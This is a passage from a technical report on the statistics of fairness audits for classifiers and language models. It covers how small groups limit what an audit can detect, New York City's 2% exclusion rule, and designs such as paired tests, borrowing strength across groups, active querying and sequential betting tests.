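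Debelak's method repeatedly splits the data by whichever attribute shows the clearest difference, applying a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes. The better version of the method kept false alarms below 5% in the main simulations. With 500 items and a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, it detected the difference 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 members, but only 32% when it had 50. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, half a standard deviation is 15 percentage points, so these simulations provide little evidence about how well the method would detect a 5-point gap.

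A common safeguard is to search one part of the data for gaps and test any that appear on the rest. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, studied such a procedure for language models. Their groups are sets of questions, such as those with long documents, rather than sets of people, but the statistics are the same. The procedure shuffles the group labels to estimate how large a gap can arise by chance, and sets a threshold from the results. A group that passes the threshold in the discovery half must then show a gap of at least 10 points, in the same direction, in the holdout half.

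In one analysis by Repantis and colleagues, only one of 34 candidate groups stood out from the shuffled results. Its error rate differed from that of the other questions by 36 points in the discovery half, but by only 5 points in the holdout half. We would expect a drop that large if luck had inflated the first result, though they note that the true difference need not be zero.

The safeguard is costly when data are scarce. The audits had between 115 and 160 questions each, and simulations of the same size gave these chances of confirming one real difference:

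| True difference in error rates | Chance of confirming it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| 10 points | 1.5% to 3.7% |
| 15 points | 3.8% to 9.7% |

The chance reached 80% only when the difference was 36 to 37 points in two of the audits and 46 to 47 points in the smallest audit, which also had the most candidates.

Most of this weakness comes from the small samples rather than the search. With 160 questions split equally between two groups chosen in advance, and an error rate of 40% in one of them, the minimum detectable gap is about 22 points. Halving the number of questions raises it to about 30 points, and the search and the holdout check raise it to 36. Because of the 10-point minimum, the procedure will almost never confirm a true gap of 5 points, even in a large audit. An auditor who cares about smaller gaps has to set a lower minimum in advance or use an ordinary significance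 test on the holdout items.

A significance test on holdout items needs a correction only for the groups that the auditor carries forward, however many the search examined. If the search proposes five groups, testing each for a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 1,020 holdout items from the group and as many from the people it is compared with. Without a holdout set, a Bonferroni correction for a search through 10,000 groups would require about 2,540 from each. The holdout approach also needs discovery items, so splitting the data in half brings the total to about 2,030 per group, a modest reduction. The main advantage of a holdout set is that the auditor doesn't have to know how many groups the search considered, a number that is often impossible to determine.

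## What can an audit conclude about a group that is too small?

The lender's auditor needs about 1,375 items from each of 30 cells, but some cells may not contain that many people. Roy and colleagues generated 12,000 synthetic patients for each disease, but many of their test cells were small. They divided the held-out patients in 18 ways, three of which combined two attributes, and this produced 78 cells. The median cell had 308 patients, 54 cells had fewer than 500, and the smallest (Black patients without insurance) had 30.

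The combined divisions also produced the largest gaps in the study. Across combinations of race and insurance, the largest gap in error rates averaged 70 points. But the smallest of these groups had about three positives, which put the minimum detectable gap at 102 points, above the maximum possible gap of 100. Roy and colleagues report these gaps but don't claim them as findings.

### The smallest gap that could ever count

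In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate this limit for selection rates. For each group size, they find the lowest refusal rate that would be significantly higher than the rate in the rest of the population. They call this boundary a resolution limit.

Suppose the lender refuses 30% of applicants overall, and a group has 10 members. Six refusals in the group are significant at the 5% level, but five are not. A measured refusal rate of 50%, which is 20 points above everyone else's, therefore counts for nothing. Their method gives these limits when the rest of the population is large:

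| Share refused overall | Refusals needed in a group of 10 | Smallest group that could ever show a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 3 |
| 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 70% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | impossible | 35 |

The last row is the most troubling because the audit can't find a disparity even if the lender refuses 90% of all applicants and every one of a group's 34 members. A group with the same chances as everyone else would be refused entirely about 2.8% of the time, which is more than the 2.5% that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in each direction. Many hiring tools and loan programs refuse most applicants, so this case is not unusual.

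Above the boundary, a significant result is possible but may still be unlikely. If the group of 10 has a true refusal rate of 60%, twice the overall rate, it will have six or more refusals only 63% of the time. In a further experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the test detected a planted 15-point gap in only 11% of cells with about six positives. It also reported a gap in 7% of the cells that had no gap, so a finding in one of the smallest cells was very weak evidence of a real gap.

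### An interval for two people

The ordinary confidence interval is unreliable for very small groups. Ferrara and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from US census data. Their test data included only two girls under 18 whose recorded race was "Other", and the ordinary 95% interval for the gap between their selection rate and everyone else's ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points. That interval is far too narrow, because two people are too few to estimate a selection rate to within about a point. The formula and the bootstrap failed because the model had given both girls the same prediction, just as they fail for a perfect score on 20 questions.

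For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian interval instead. The auditor counts selected and refused people inside and outside the group, which gives four counts. The method starts by treating every division of the population among these four categories as equally likely. This assumption, called a flat prior, has the effect of adding one imaginary person to each count. A computer then draws thousands of possible divisions, weighted by how well they fit the counts, and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95% of those gaps form the interval, and the auditor reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

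In the group of 10, with six refusals, the interval for the refusal rate is 30.8% to 83.3%, which just excludes the overall rate of 30%. With five refusals, the interval is 23.4% to 76.6%, which includes it. For the two girls, the interval for the gap runs from −19 to +49 points, which much better reflects how little an audit can conclude from two people.

But the prior strongly influences the result for such a small group. When Ferrara and colleagues used priors based on the training data instead of the flat one, the upper limit for the two girls dropped from 49 points to between 0 and 4 points. For a group of 210 people, the same change moved the limits by little more than a point.

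A Bayesian interval also doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms. If the group of 10 has the same 30% refusal rate as everyone else, six or more refusals will occur by chance 4.7% of the time, nearly double the intended 2.5%. An exact binomial test would require seven refusals. An auditor who expects the lender to challenge the result should probably use the exact test.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed rule flagged the model in about half of 20 random splits, while their test gave the same answer every time. They count this consistency as an advantage, and it does prevent false alarms, but it is also what we would expect from a test that can hardly ever flag a small group.

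### Presumed fair or presumed unfair

If a test starts by assuming no disparity, a group below the resolution limit passes by default. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, compare this default with its opposite. They ask whether the model meets the same minimum accuracy, c, for every group, rather than whether it is equally accurate for all of them.

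Their "optimist" presumes that the model is fair. If the measured accuracy in a group of n people is a, the optimist declares the model unfair only if

a + 1.64√(a(1 − a)/n) < c

for some group. The "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair, and declares it fair only if

a − 1.64√(a(1 − a)/n) > c

for every group.

Suppose the minimum accuracy is 75% and the lender's classifier is right for 40 of the 50 people in a group. Its measured accuracy is 80%, with a lower limit of 70.7% and an upper limit of 89.3%. The optimist passes the model because the upper limit is above 75%, while the pessimist fails it because the lower limit is below 75%. If the measured accuracy stayed at 80%, they would agree only once the group had about 173 people.

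With smaller groups, the presumption can determine the verdict before the auditor has tested anyone. Using exact limits and the same 75% minimum, a group of two can't fail the optimist's test even if the classifier is wrong about both people. A group of 10 can't pass the pessimist's test even if the classifier is right about all 10. Since the pessimist requires every group to pass, a single cell of 10 people would be enough to fail any model whatsoever. (The formula above has the opposite flaw. If the classifier is right about everyone in a group, even a group of one person passes.)

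Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's presumption may be more appropriate when the ethical risks are greater. Like Cen and Alur, they worry that presuming fairness discourages the model's owner from collecting data. To test this, they trained models on growing shares of 18 standard datasets and calculated the highest minimum accuracy each model could claim under each presumption. Both figures tended to rise with more data, which they take as a sign that presuming fairness does not discourage data collection in practice.

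That evidence is not very reassuring for audits. More training data usually makes a model better, and the improvement can outweigh the effect of a narrower interval. Extra test items don't improve a finished model, so its owner still has a reason to withhold them.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that auditors should hold every group to the same standard, whichever presumption they choose. They object to an earlier method by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of people. Weighting shrinks the 70-point gap to 0.7 points, which would pass a tolerance of 1 point. With that tolerance, no group smaller than 1% of the population could fail.

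### New York City's 2% rule

New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of hiring tools. The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it "represents less than 2% of the data being used for the bias audit". The published summary must then include the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate, or their scoring rate if the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them. A reader could therefore calculate the missing ratio.

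This provision took effect in May 2023 and is still in the city's published rules. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) included New York City in its November list of places that require measurable bias controls. However, the state comptroller reported significant gaps in enforcement in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

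The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law doesn't require employers to act on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department has set no specific standard for statistical significance, so the auditor decides whether there is enough data.

The exclusion can remove a whole ethnic group from the impact ratios. In the city's own worked example, 41 of the roughly 2,570 applicants (1.6%) are Native American, so an auditor could leave out the whole group, as well as the separate categories for Native American men (24) and women (17). The example does report a ratio of 0.85 for the group, but with only 41 people, its 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 1.21. The tool might be treating Native American applicants much worse than white applicants, or somewhat better.

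A second example in the rules has only 168 applicants, including four Pacific Islander men and four Pacific Islander women. Each group is 2.4% of the data, so the auditor can't leave it out under the 2% rule, although the same rule allows an auditor to drop a group of 41 from a larger dataset. Three of the four men reached the higher scores, for an impact ratio of 1.00. Two of the four women did, for a ratio of 0.67. This is well below 0.8, the level under which a US rule of thumb treats a difference as a sign of discrimination, but if one more of the four women had reached the higher scores, their ratio would also have been 1.00.

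A percentage cut-off is a poor substitute for a minimum count because sampling error depends on the number of people in the group. Two percent of 1,000 applicants is 20 people, and a selection rate near 50% then has a margin of error of about 22 points. Two percent of 1,000,000 applicants is 20,000 people, which reduces the margin to 0.7 points. The rule lets auditors exclude a group just below the cut-off in either case, even though the larger dataset would give a very precise estimate of its selection rate.

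To detect a drop in the selection rate from 40% to 35% with 80% power, an auditor needs about 730 people from the smaller group, or about 36,500 applicants in all if that group makes up 2% of the data. In most smaller datasets, groups that make up well over 2% of the data will also be too small, and the rule does not flag them.

### Verdicts that depend on rounding

When the interval for a gap includes the tolerance, details unrelated to fairness can decide whether a model passes. In *Same Model, Different People*, changing the numerical settings altered 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the 5-point tolerance and none of the other 43. The models, test records, decision thresholds and audit code stayed the same.

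Some runs changed only the arithmetic, such as how precisely the hardware rounded numbers before multiplying them. On one type of chip, this changed 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions but none of the 60 verdicts. All six verdicts that changed came from running models at reduced precision, which is common and can also involve rounding the model's weights or using different software.

The researchers chose this split between 17 and 43 after the results were in. All six changes are also among the 17 verdicts closest to the limit, so distance from the limit would explain them equally well. A second, larger language model provided a cleaner test because the researchers fixed the rule for the split in advance. Two of its five unsettled verdicts changed, and none of the other 15 did. An exploratory test at a different decision threshold produced one exception, a verdict that changed even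 though its interval excluded the limit.

Both of the larger model's changes came from one audit by sex. At reduced precision, the model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and it passed because the gap in selection rates fell from 5.7 points to 4.2. When it had to select the original number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed again.

The study audited only groups with at least 100 records. Results for smaller groups would be more fragile, because one changed decision in a group of 40 moves the selection rate by 2.5 percentage points. The study recommends that the auditor declare in advance which computing configurations the audit covers, because an owner who chose them could pick one that passes. It also recommends stating whether sampling error leaves each verdict on a gap unsettled.

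### What to do about the group

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group as unresolved when the data can't establish a disparity. It suggests collecting more data, merging groups or examining the decision process.

More data is the best remedy when it exists. Under New York City's guidance, auditors can combine historical data from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data if the historical data are insufficient. They can't use software to guess applicants' race or sex. But an audit with 41 Native American applicants would need about 730 to detect a 5-point gap, and a hospital or small employer may never see that many people from the group.

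Merging groups narrows the interval, but the result then describes the combined group rather than each group in it. Adding the 119 Pacific Islander applicants in the city's first example to the 41 Native Americans gives a group of 160, of whom the tool selected 70, or 44%. The 95% interval for the impact ratio narrows to about 0.70 to 1.02. The two groups have almost identical selection rates in this example, so merging them hides little. If the tool had instead selected 62 of the Pacific Islanders and only 8 of the Native Americans, the merged result would be the same, but it would hide a selection rate of 20% for Native Americans. An auditor should merge groups only when there is a reason to expect the tool to treat them alike, and should publish the separate counts anyway. Some statistical methods use information from other groups without merging them completely.

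Reporting a group as unresolved has no downside and should be the minimum. The entry would give the number of people, the measured gap, its confidence interval and the minimum detectable gap. Readers need the last figure to interpret a result that is not significant. In Roy and colleagues' data, the gap between age groups was 11 points and not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The minimum detectable gap for age was 33 points, so the audit had little chance of finding a gap of 11, and its result should not be read as a clean one.

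Someone must still decide whether to use the model while a result is unresolved, and that decision again depends on which of the two presumptions they adopt. For a tool that decides who gets a loan or medical care, it seems reasonable to allow use only with a plan to collect the missing data by a set date. Without a deadline, the result will probably stay unresolved, because the model's owner has little to gain from resolving it.

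If there is reason to suspect harm but the group is too small for any test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the procedure makes decisions, which features it uses, how group membership could affect the outcome through those features, and what the organization's documents show about its practice. Suppose the lender's software automatically refuses anyone without five years of domestic credit history. An auditor can tell that this rule will exclude recent immigrants without having to test the software on any of them. Whether the requirement is justified is a separate question that a larger sample would not answer.

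This kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic for proxies, which are features that stand in for group membership. It replaces the suspected proxies in the disadvantaged group's records with typical values from another group and measures how much the predictions change. With the correct list of proxies, the diagnostic identified the cause of the disparity, or its absence, in all 144 test cases. With the wrong list, it missed all 48 cases in which the model's use of proxies had caused the disparity, and nothing in its output indicated the error.

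## Can better designs reduce the number of items?

An auditor who can't get more items from a small group can try to learn more from the ones available. Several designs do this. Some reduce the number of queries, which are runs of the model on an item, and others reduce the number of labels, which are the items' correct answers. The lender's classifier costs almost nothing to run, but each label requires someone to follow a loan until the borrower repays or defaults. An outside auditor of a commercial language model may have plenty of labeled items but have to pay for every query.

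### Showing the model the same case twice

In a paired design, the model sees each case twice with only the group attribute changed, such as the name on a job application. A case that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, so much of the sampling error cancels, unlike in independent samples. If r is the correlation between the two results, the variance of the difference for one pair is

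σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B.

When the two variances are equal, the variance of the difference between paired groups is (1 − r) times the variance for independent groups. A correlation of r = 0.7 therefore reduces the number of items needed per group by 70%.

For answers that are right or wrong, the auditor can calculate the variance from the pairs that disagree. If the model is right only on version A in a share b of pairs, and only on version B in a share c, the gap is b − c and the variance is b + c − (b − c)². For accuracies of 90% and 85%, this gives:

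| Right on version A only | Right on version B only | Correlation | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 0 | 683 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.33 | 464 |
| 7% | 2% | 0.61 | 275 |
| 6% | 1% | 0.70 | 212 |

Each pair takes two queries but only one label. With a correlation of 0.70, the audit needs 212 labels and 424 queries, instead of 1,366 of each. Using one label per pair assumes that the correct answer is the same for both versions, which may be false in medicine, where a patient's sex can change the most likely diagnosis.

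The saving can be much larger. In the hiring audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, the minimum detectable gap was 0.47 points instead of about 8. That reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.997, which was so high because the models' yes-or-no decisions hardly ever depended on the name.

But a paired audit detects only the direct effect of the attribute. Suppose the lender's classifier never receives an applicant's group but refuses people with short credit histories, which are more common among good payers in group B. Changing an applicant's group then never changes the decision, so the audit measures a gap of exactly zero, although the classifier still refuses good payers from group B more often. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about training data, where deleting the group attribute doesn't work because correlated attributes can bring the bias back.

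Auditors also tend to write the cases for such tests themselves. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-made templates often fail to reflect real use. An audit can measure very precisely how a model treats a dozen invented profiles but reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

Pairing real people avoids both problems. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proves that the average difference in decisions is the same however the auditor pairs members of two groups, as long as the pairing doesn't change the makeup of either group. The auditor could therefore match applicants by income rank within each group, which should make the paired decisions more alike without hiding any of the gap. This would probably save fewer items than pairing two versions of one person, since two people with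 the same rank differ more.

### Borrowing from other groups

Pairing real people doesn't help much when a group contains only six of them. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) divided 5,000 diabetes patients into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and eight had fewer than 10, including Hispanic women over 80, with six.

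Other groups may contain relevant information, because a model that works well for most groups probably works fairly well for the next one too. The simplest way to use it is to pull each group's measured accuracy toward the average. In an approach called empirical Bayes, which Herlihy and colleagues include in their comparison, the estimate for a cell of n items is

average + (n/(n + k)) × (measured accuracy − average),

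where k is the variance of a single item divided by the variance of true accuracy between cells. Suppose the average accuracy across the lender's 30 cells is 90% and true accuracies typically differ from it by 3 points. Then k is 0.09/0.03² = 100, so the formula treats every cell as if it had 100 extra items with an accuracy of 90%. For a cell of 20 items, the typical error falls from 6.7 points to 2.7. Without borrowing, that precision would take 120 items.

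The saving depends on the cell being like the others. If the classifier is only 70% accurate in one cell, the formula gives these estimates on average:

| Items in the cell | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86.7% |
| 200 | 76.7% |
| 1,375 | 71.4% |

With 20 items, a 20-point shortfall appears as 3.3 points, an error of almost 17 points. The plain measurement would typically be off by about 10 points, which is still poor but better. So the method is most misleading about cells with large shortfalls, which are the ones a fairness audit is meant to find.

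More elaborate methods pull each group's estimate toward a pattern across groups instead of a single average. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) fits a statistical model that predicts the audited model's score from a person's group, other characteristics and true outcome. It then simulates scores from the fitted model and calculates each group's performance from them. The estimate for Black men aged 39 to 52 can thus use data from white men of the same age and from younger Black men.

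To test this, Miller and colleagues simulated heart-risk scores for five million people, so that they knew the true performance in every group. They then drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people. In each of six settings, at least one version of the method gave more accurate estimates than estimating each group separately. They also tested the method on samples of 5,000 from real hospital records. In both tests, the estimates improved most for the smallest groups.

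Assuming the wrong pattern can make the estimates worse, though. When the scores depended on combinations of attributes, a version that left them out had much larger errors than the separate estimates, even for some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues therefore check how well the pattern predicts data held back from fitting, and return to the separate estimates if it predicts poorly. That check also needs data, so it will be weakest in the smallest groups.

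Herlihy and colleagues model the performance measure itself, so their method also works for models that don't produce scores. They treat each group's performance as a sum of contributions from its race, age, sex and other characteristics, plus a term for that particular group. A penalty keeps the contributions small unless the data support larger ones. With no penalty, the results are the same as estimating each group separately, and with a very large one, every group gets the same estimate. They choose a penalty in between by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits their model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

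Structured regression was tested on 20 samples of 5,000 drawn from 73,988 hospital admissions, with the full set taken as the truth. Its estimates were much more accurate than those made from each group's data alone, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, and more accurate than those of Miller and colleagues. Empirical Bayes did about as well. The main advantage of structured regression is that it comes with usable confidence intervals, which contained the truth about as often as they should, while those of Miller and colleagues contained it too rarely.

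The intervals were at most 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, equivalent to having about 56% more items. A group of 20 would then be as informative as a group of 31, which is still far too small to detect a gap of 5 points. The method can therefore give a reasonable best guess for a group of 20, but not enough evidence for a verdict. For false negative rates, the intervals remained so wide that Herlihy and colleagues concluded only that the sample was too small.

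A fitted pattern can also hide unfairness in combinations of attributes. The classifier described earlier is 95% accurate for young women and older men but 85% accurate for older women and young men. A model that only added the separate effects of sex and age would predict 90% for all four groups. Structured regression also has a term for each group, but with 20 items a 5-point deviation is smaller than one standard error, so the penalty would probably remove it.

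In a test on speech recognition, the regression moved the error estimates for Black men, who had the most errors, and white women, who had the fewest, toward the mean. The effect was stronger when the analysis counted the 105 speakers instead of their 4,282 recordings. Because the largest gap is between these two groups, an audit using the regression estimates would report a smaller maximum gap. This may correct for a gap exaggerated by chance, but it may also understate a real difference. An auditor could reasonably use the regression estimates to decide which groups to sample next, and should publish them alongside the results calculated from each group's data alone.

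### Letting earlier answers choose the next query

In an active audit, the auditor uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next test items. Hartmann and colleagues built BAFA, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor, to audit language models this way. It measures the difference in c statistic between two groups. The c statistic shows how well the model ranks positive items above negative ones.

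BAFA starts with a small stratified sample. It then trains two small stand-in models that must both reproduce the audited model's scores on the items queried so far. One makes the gap across the whole pool as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these two values. BAFA next queries the items on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains both models, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

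The table shows how many queries it took for the average error to fall below a target, over 20 runs:

| Task | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech in news comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Detecting hate speech in news comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |
| Inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |

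The 41-fold reduction on hate speech comes from an easy case. Hartmann and colleagues deliberately trained the audited model to have a large gap of about 0.14, and it was closely related to the stand-ins. For the biographies, they audited GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model with gaps of about 0.02 to 0.045, and the reduction was fivefold. An average error of 0.02 is also not very informative when the gap itself may be 0.02.

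Much of the saving comes from the stand-ins rather than from choosing items cleverly. With stand-ins and an ordinary stratified sample, meeting the stricter target took 457 queries for hate speech and 512 for the biographies.

The method therefore depends on how well the stand-ins can imitate the audited model. The range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for hate speech, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee when the stand-ins differ from the audited model.

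BAFA saves no labels, because it assumes that the auditor already knows the label and group of every item in the pool, which held about 50,000 items in these tests. It would not help the lender's auditor, who can run the classifier on every labeled case. It also cannot remove the sampling error in the pool. If a pool has 500 items per group and the accuracies are 90% and 85%, the estimated gap for future cases has a margin of error of about 4 points, even if the auditor knows the model's answer to every item.

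Ajarra and Basu's method needs no labels, because it measures only differences in selection rates. Each query presents one person from every group, and the model's owner returns only the differences between the decisions. With two groups, the answer is 1 if the model selects only the first person, −1 if it selects only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The auditor keeps every rule that could have produced the answers so far, which Ajarra and Basu call bias probes, and queries combinations of people on which those rules disagree. The auditor then calculates the gap in selection rates from one of the remaining rules.

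Halving the error takes four times as many queries with random sampling. Ajarra and Basu prove that their method needs at most about twice as many if the audited model belongs to a known family of sufficiently simple rules, such as linear classifiers. A modern language model would not meet that condition.

On three standard datasets, the method generally had a smaller error after 1,000 queries than random sampling from each group. Because both used the same number of queries, the comparison shows a gain in precision, not how many queries the method saves. On the COMPAS data, the error for a linear model was about 0.002 percentage points. An error that small can only apply to an estimate of the gap within the pool, not among future defendants.

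The saving also shrinks if the model's owner falsifies answers. Ajarra and Basu protect against this by asking many similar queries and taking the most common answer. By their formula, if the owner falsifies one answer in ten, an audit planned for 1,000 queries would need about 42,000, or about 42 for each original query.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

With the methods above, the auditor still has to decide when to stop. Testing after every batch of items and stopping at the first significant result invalidates an ordinary test, because each look adds another chance of a false finding. With a 5% significance level and a fair model, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14% after five equally spaced looks and 25% after 20, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

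A sequential test allows the auditor to look after every item. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one as a game. A skeptic starts with $1 and bets that the model is unfair. In each round the auditor takes one person from each group and multiplies the skeptic's money by

1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B),

where Y is 1 if the model approves the person and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the stake, which the skeptic must choose before seeing the result.

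If the approval rates are equal, the average multiplier is 1, so no choice of stakes makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop and declare the model unfair as soon as the skeptic has $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false finding over the whole audit. For a different significance level α, the threshold is 1/α.

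Suppose the lender's auditor uses this game to compare true positive rates, drawing one good payer from each group per round. Each round, the skeptic bets 23% of their money that group B has the lower rate. The money grows by 23% when the classifier approves only the person from group A, shrinks by 23% when it approves only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same. If the rates are 90% for group A and 85% for group B, the skeptic reaches $20 after about 530 pairs on average. If group B's rate is 75%, the average is about 115 pairs.

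The auditor saves most in the second case. An ordinary one-sided test designed for a 5-point gap would need 538 pairs even if the gap turned out to be 15 points. A sequential test saves both labels and queries if the auditor labels items and queries the model as the audit proceeds.

An auditor who may stop early must be ready to test up to roughly 770 pairs, instead of 538, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap. If the model is fair, the audit will usually run to that maximum. When the audit does stop early, the measured gap tends to be larger than the true one, because the audit stops when the evidence happens to be strong.

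The example also assumes a well-chosen stake. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each result, so their test can find a gap in either direction without a prior guess at its size. This test usually takes longer than one that uses the ideal stake. They also extend the method to test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, and to handle data whose collection probabilities change over time, as long as the auditor knows or can estimate those probabilities.

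One refinement applies when the budget runs out before the skeptic reaches $20. The auditor may draw a random number U between 0 and 1, once, and declare the model unfair if the skeptic has at least 20U dollars. If the skeptic has $8, the model has a 40% chance of being declared unfair. The rule adds power and keeps the false positive rate within 5%, but it would be awkward in a regulatory audit because few regulators would want to defend a penalty that depended on a random draw.

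### Correcting cheap predictions

An auditor may be able to predict most of a model's results without testing it on every item. Suppose the auditor uses earlier models' results to predict that a new model will answer 93% of 10,000 questions correctly. The auditor then tests the model on a random 400 of them and finds that its accuracy is 4 points lower than predicted for those questions, so the auditor lowers the estimate for all 10,000 to 89%.

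The correction removes the bias in the predictions, so only their remaining errors contribute to the margin of error. If the predictions are well calibrated and have a correlation r with the actual results, the variance is multiplied by 1 − r². At 90% accuracy, a margin of 2 points normally takes 865 items. A correlation of 0.71 would halve that number, and cutting it to a fifth would require a correlation of about 0.89. Useless predictions wouldn't reduce the number of items, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

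Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine this correction with active selection of questions. They use earlier models' results to estimate a few abilities for each model and the abilities that each question requires. From these estimates, they predict the chance that a new model will answer each question correctly, and they update the predictions after every answer. The method favors questions with uncertain outcomes and those that reveal most about the new model. If selection depended only on uncertainty, a question with a predicted 50% chance of success would be about five times as likely to be chosen as one with a 99% chance. To correct for unequal chances of selection, the estimate divides each prediction error by the question's chance of selection, as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator does.

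In tests on two sets of benchmarks, covering more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions, the method needed up to five times fewer queries than random sampling to give equally narrow intervals. The intervals remain valid in large samples even if the estimated abilities are wrong. A simple version of the interval that is guaranteed to be valid for any sample size would be useless, because its margin of error is 157 percentage points with 1,200 queries.

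Predictions alone offer no such protection. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the new model has answered no questions from the task, and the prediction relies on its results on other tasks and on other models' results on this one. Wu and colleagues point out that almost all earlier methods for evaluating models on a fraction of the questions give no guarantee without assumptions about how models behave. In a fairness audit, if every earlier model did equally well for two groups, an uncorrected prediction will tend to miss a gap that first appears in the new model.

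Even with the correction, Wu and colleagues estimate accuracy only on a fixed set of questions, not on similar new ones. The method also needs earlier models' results on the same items, which a lender with one custom classifier may not have. To measure a gap, the auditor must correct the predictions within each group, so the correction for a group of 20 items can still use at most those 20.

Wu and colleagues' method saves queries, and also expert time if someone has to grade each answer. The same correction can save expert labels when the predictor is an automated grader. The auditor grades every answer automatically, has experts grade a random subset, and subtracts the grader's average error on that subset. This works only if the subset includes enough items from each group, because the grader can make different mistakes for different groups.

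### A bound without test items

Zhang and colleagues go further and use no test items. In their system, FairZK, a company calculates a limit on its model's unfairness from the model's weights and summary statistics about the population. The company then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the weights.

The statistics are the difference δ between the two groups' averages for each input, and the greatest distance Δ of any individual's value from their group's average. For a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a score between 0 and 1, the gap in average scores is at most

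0.25 |Σwδ| + 0.5 Σ|w|Δ,

where w is the weight on each input. The 0.25 is the steepest slope of the curve that turns the sum into a score. The first term covers the difference between average members of the two groups, and the second covers everyone who isn't average.

The second term usually makes the bound too large to limit the gap. For example, a model might have one input, income on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of 4. If the groups' average incomes are 0.6 and 0.5, the first term is 0.25 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.1. If someone in the first group has an income of 0, which is 0.6 below the group's average, the second term is 0.5 × 4 × 0.6 = 1.2. The bound is then 1.3, although no gap can exceed 1.

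The same thing happened with every model that Zhang and colleagues tested. For one logistic regression, the actual gap in selection rates was 0.192 and the bound was 10.32. For neural networks, the bounds ranged from about 10 to 2,022. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the bound as a score for comparing models with the same structure on the same population. Among the three versions of each model they tested, a fairer version always had a lower score. But the difference in scores poorly reflects how much fairer one version is than another. In one comparison, the actual gap fell from 0.095 to 0.007 while the score fell only from 57.0 to 54.8.

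The proof takes under six minutes for a network with 47 million parameters, but it guarantees only that the company did the calculation correctly. The result still depends on whether the statistics describe the people who will apply. National census figures may not describe a lender's applicants, and a small cell needs its own statistics.

The bound doesn't measure accuracy either. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis extends to true positive rates, but the statistics would then have to cover only people whose true outcome is positive, and identifying those people requires labels. Even for selection rates, the formula bounds the gap between the groups' average scores, not the gap between their selection rates. If a model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.51 and everyone in group B a score of 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.50 would approve all of group A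 and none of group B.

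## How many audits can a pool support if each item is used once?

Suppose the lender's auditor has collected a pool of 60,000 labeled items and wants to use it for more than one audit. An item can be reused until the lender sees it. After that, the lender can train on it, so it is no longer a fair test of the lender's next model. How long the pool lasts therefore depends on whether an audit reveals its items to the lender.

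### When an audit exposes its items

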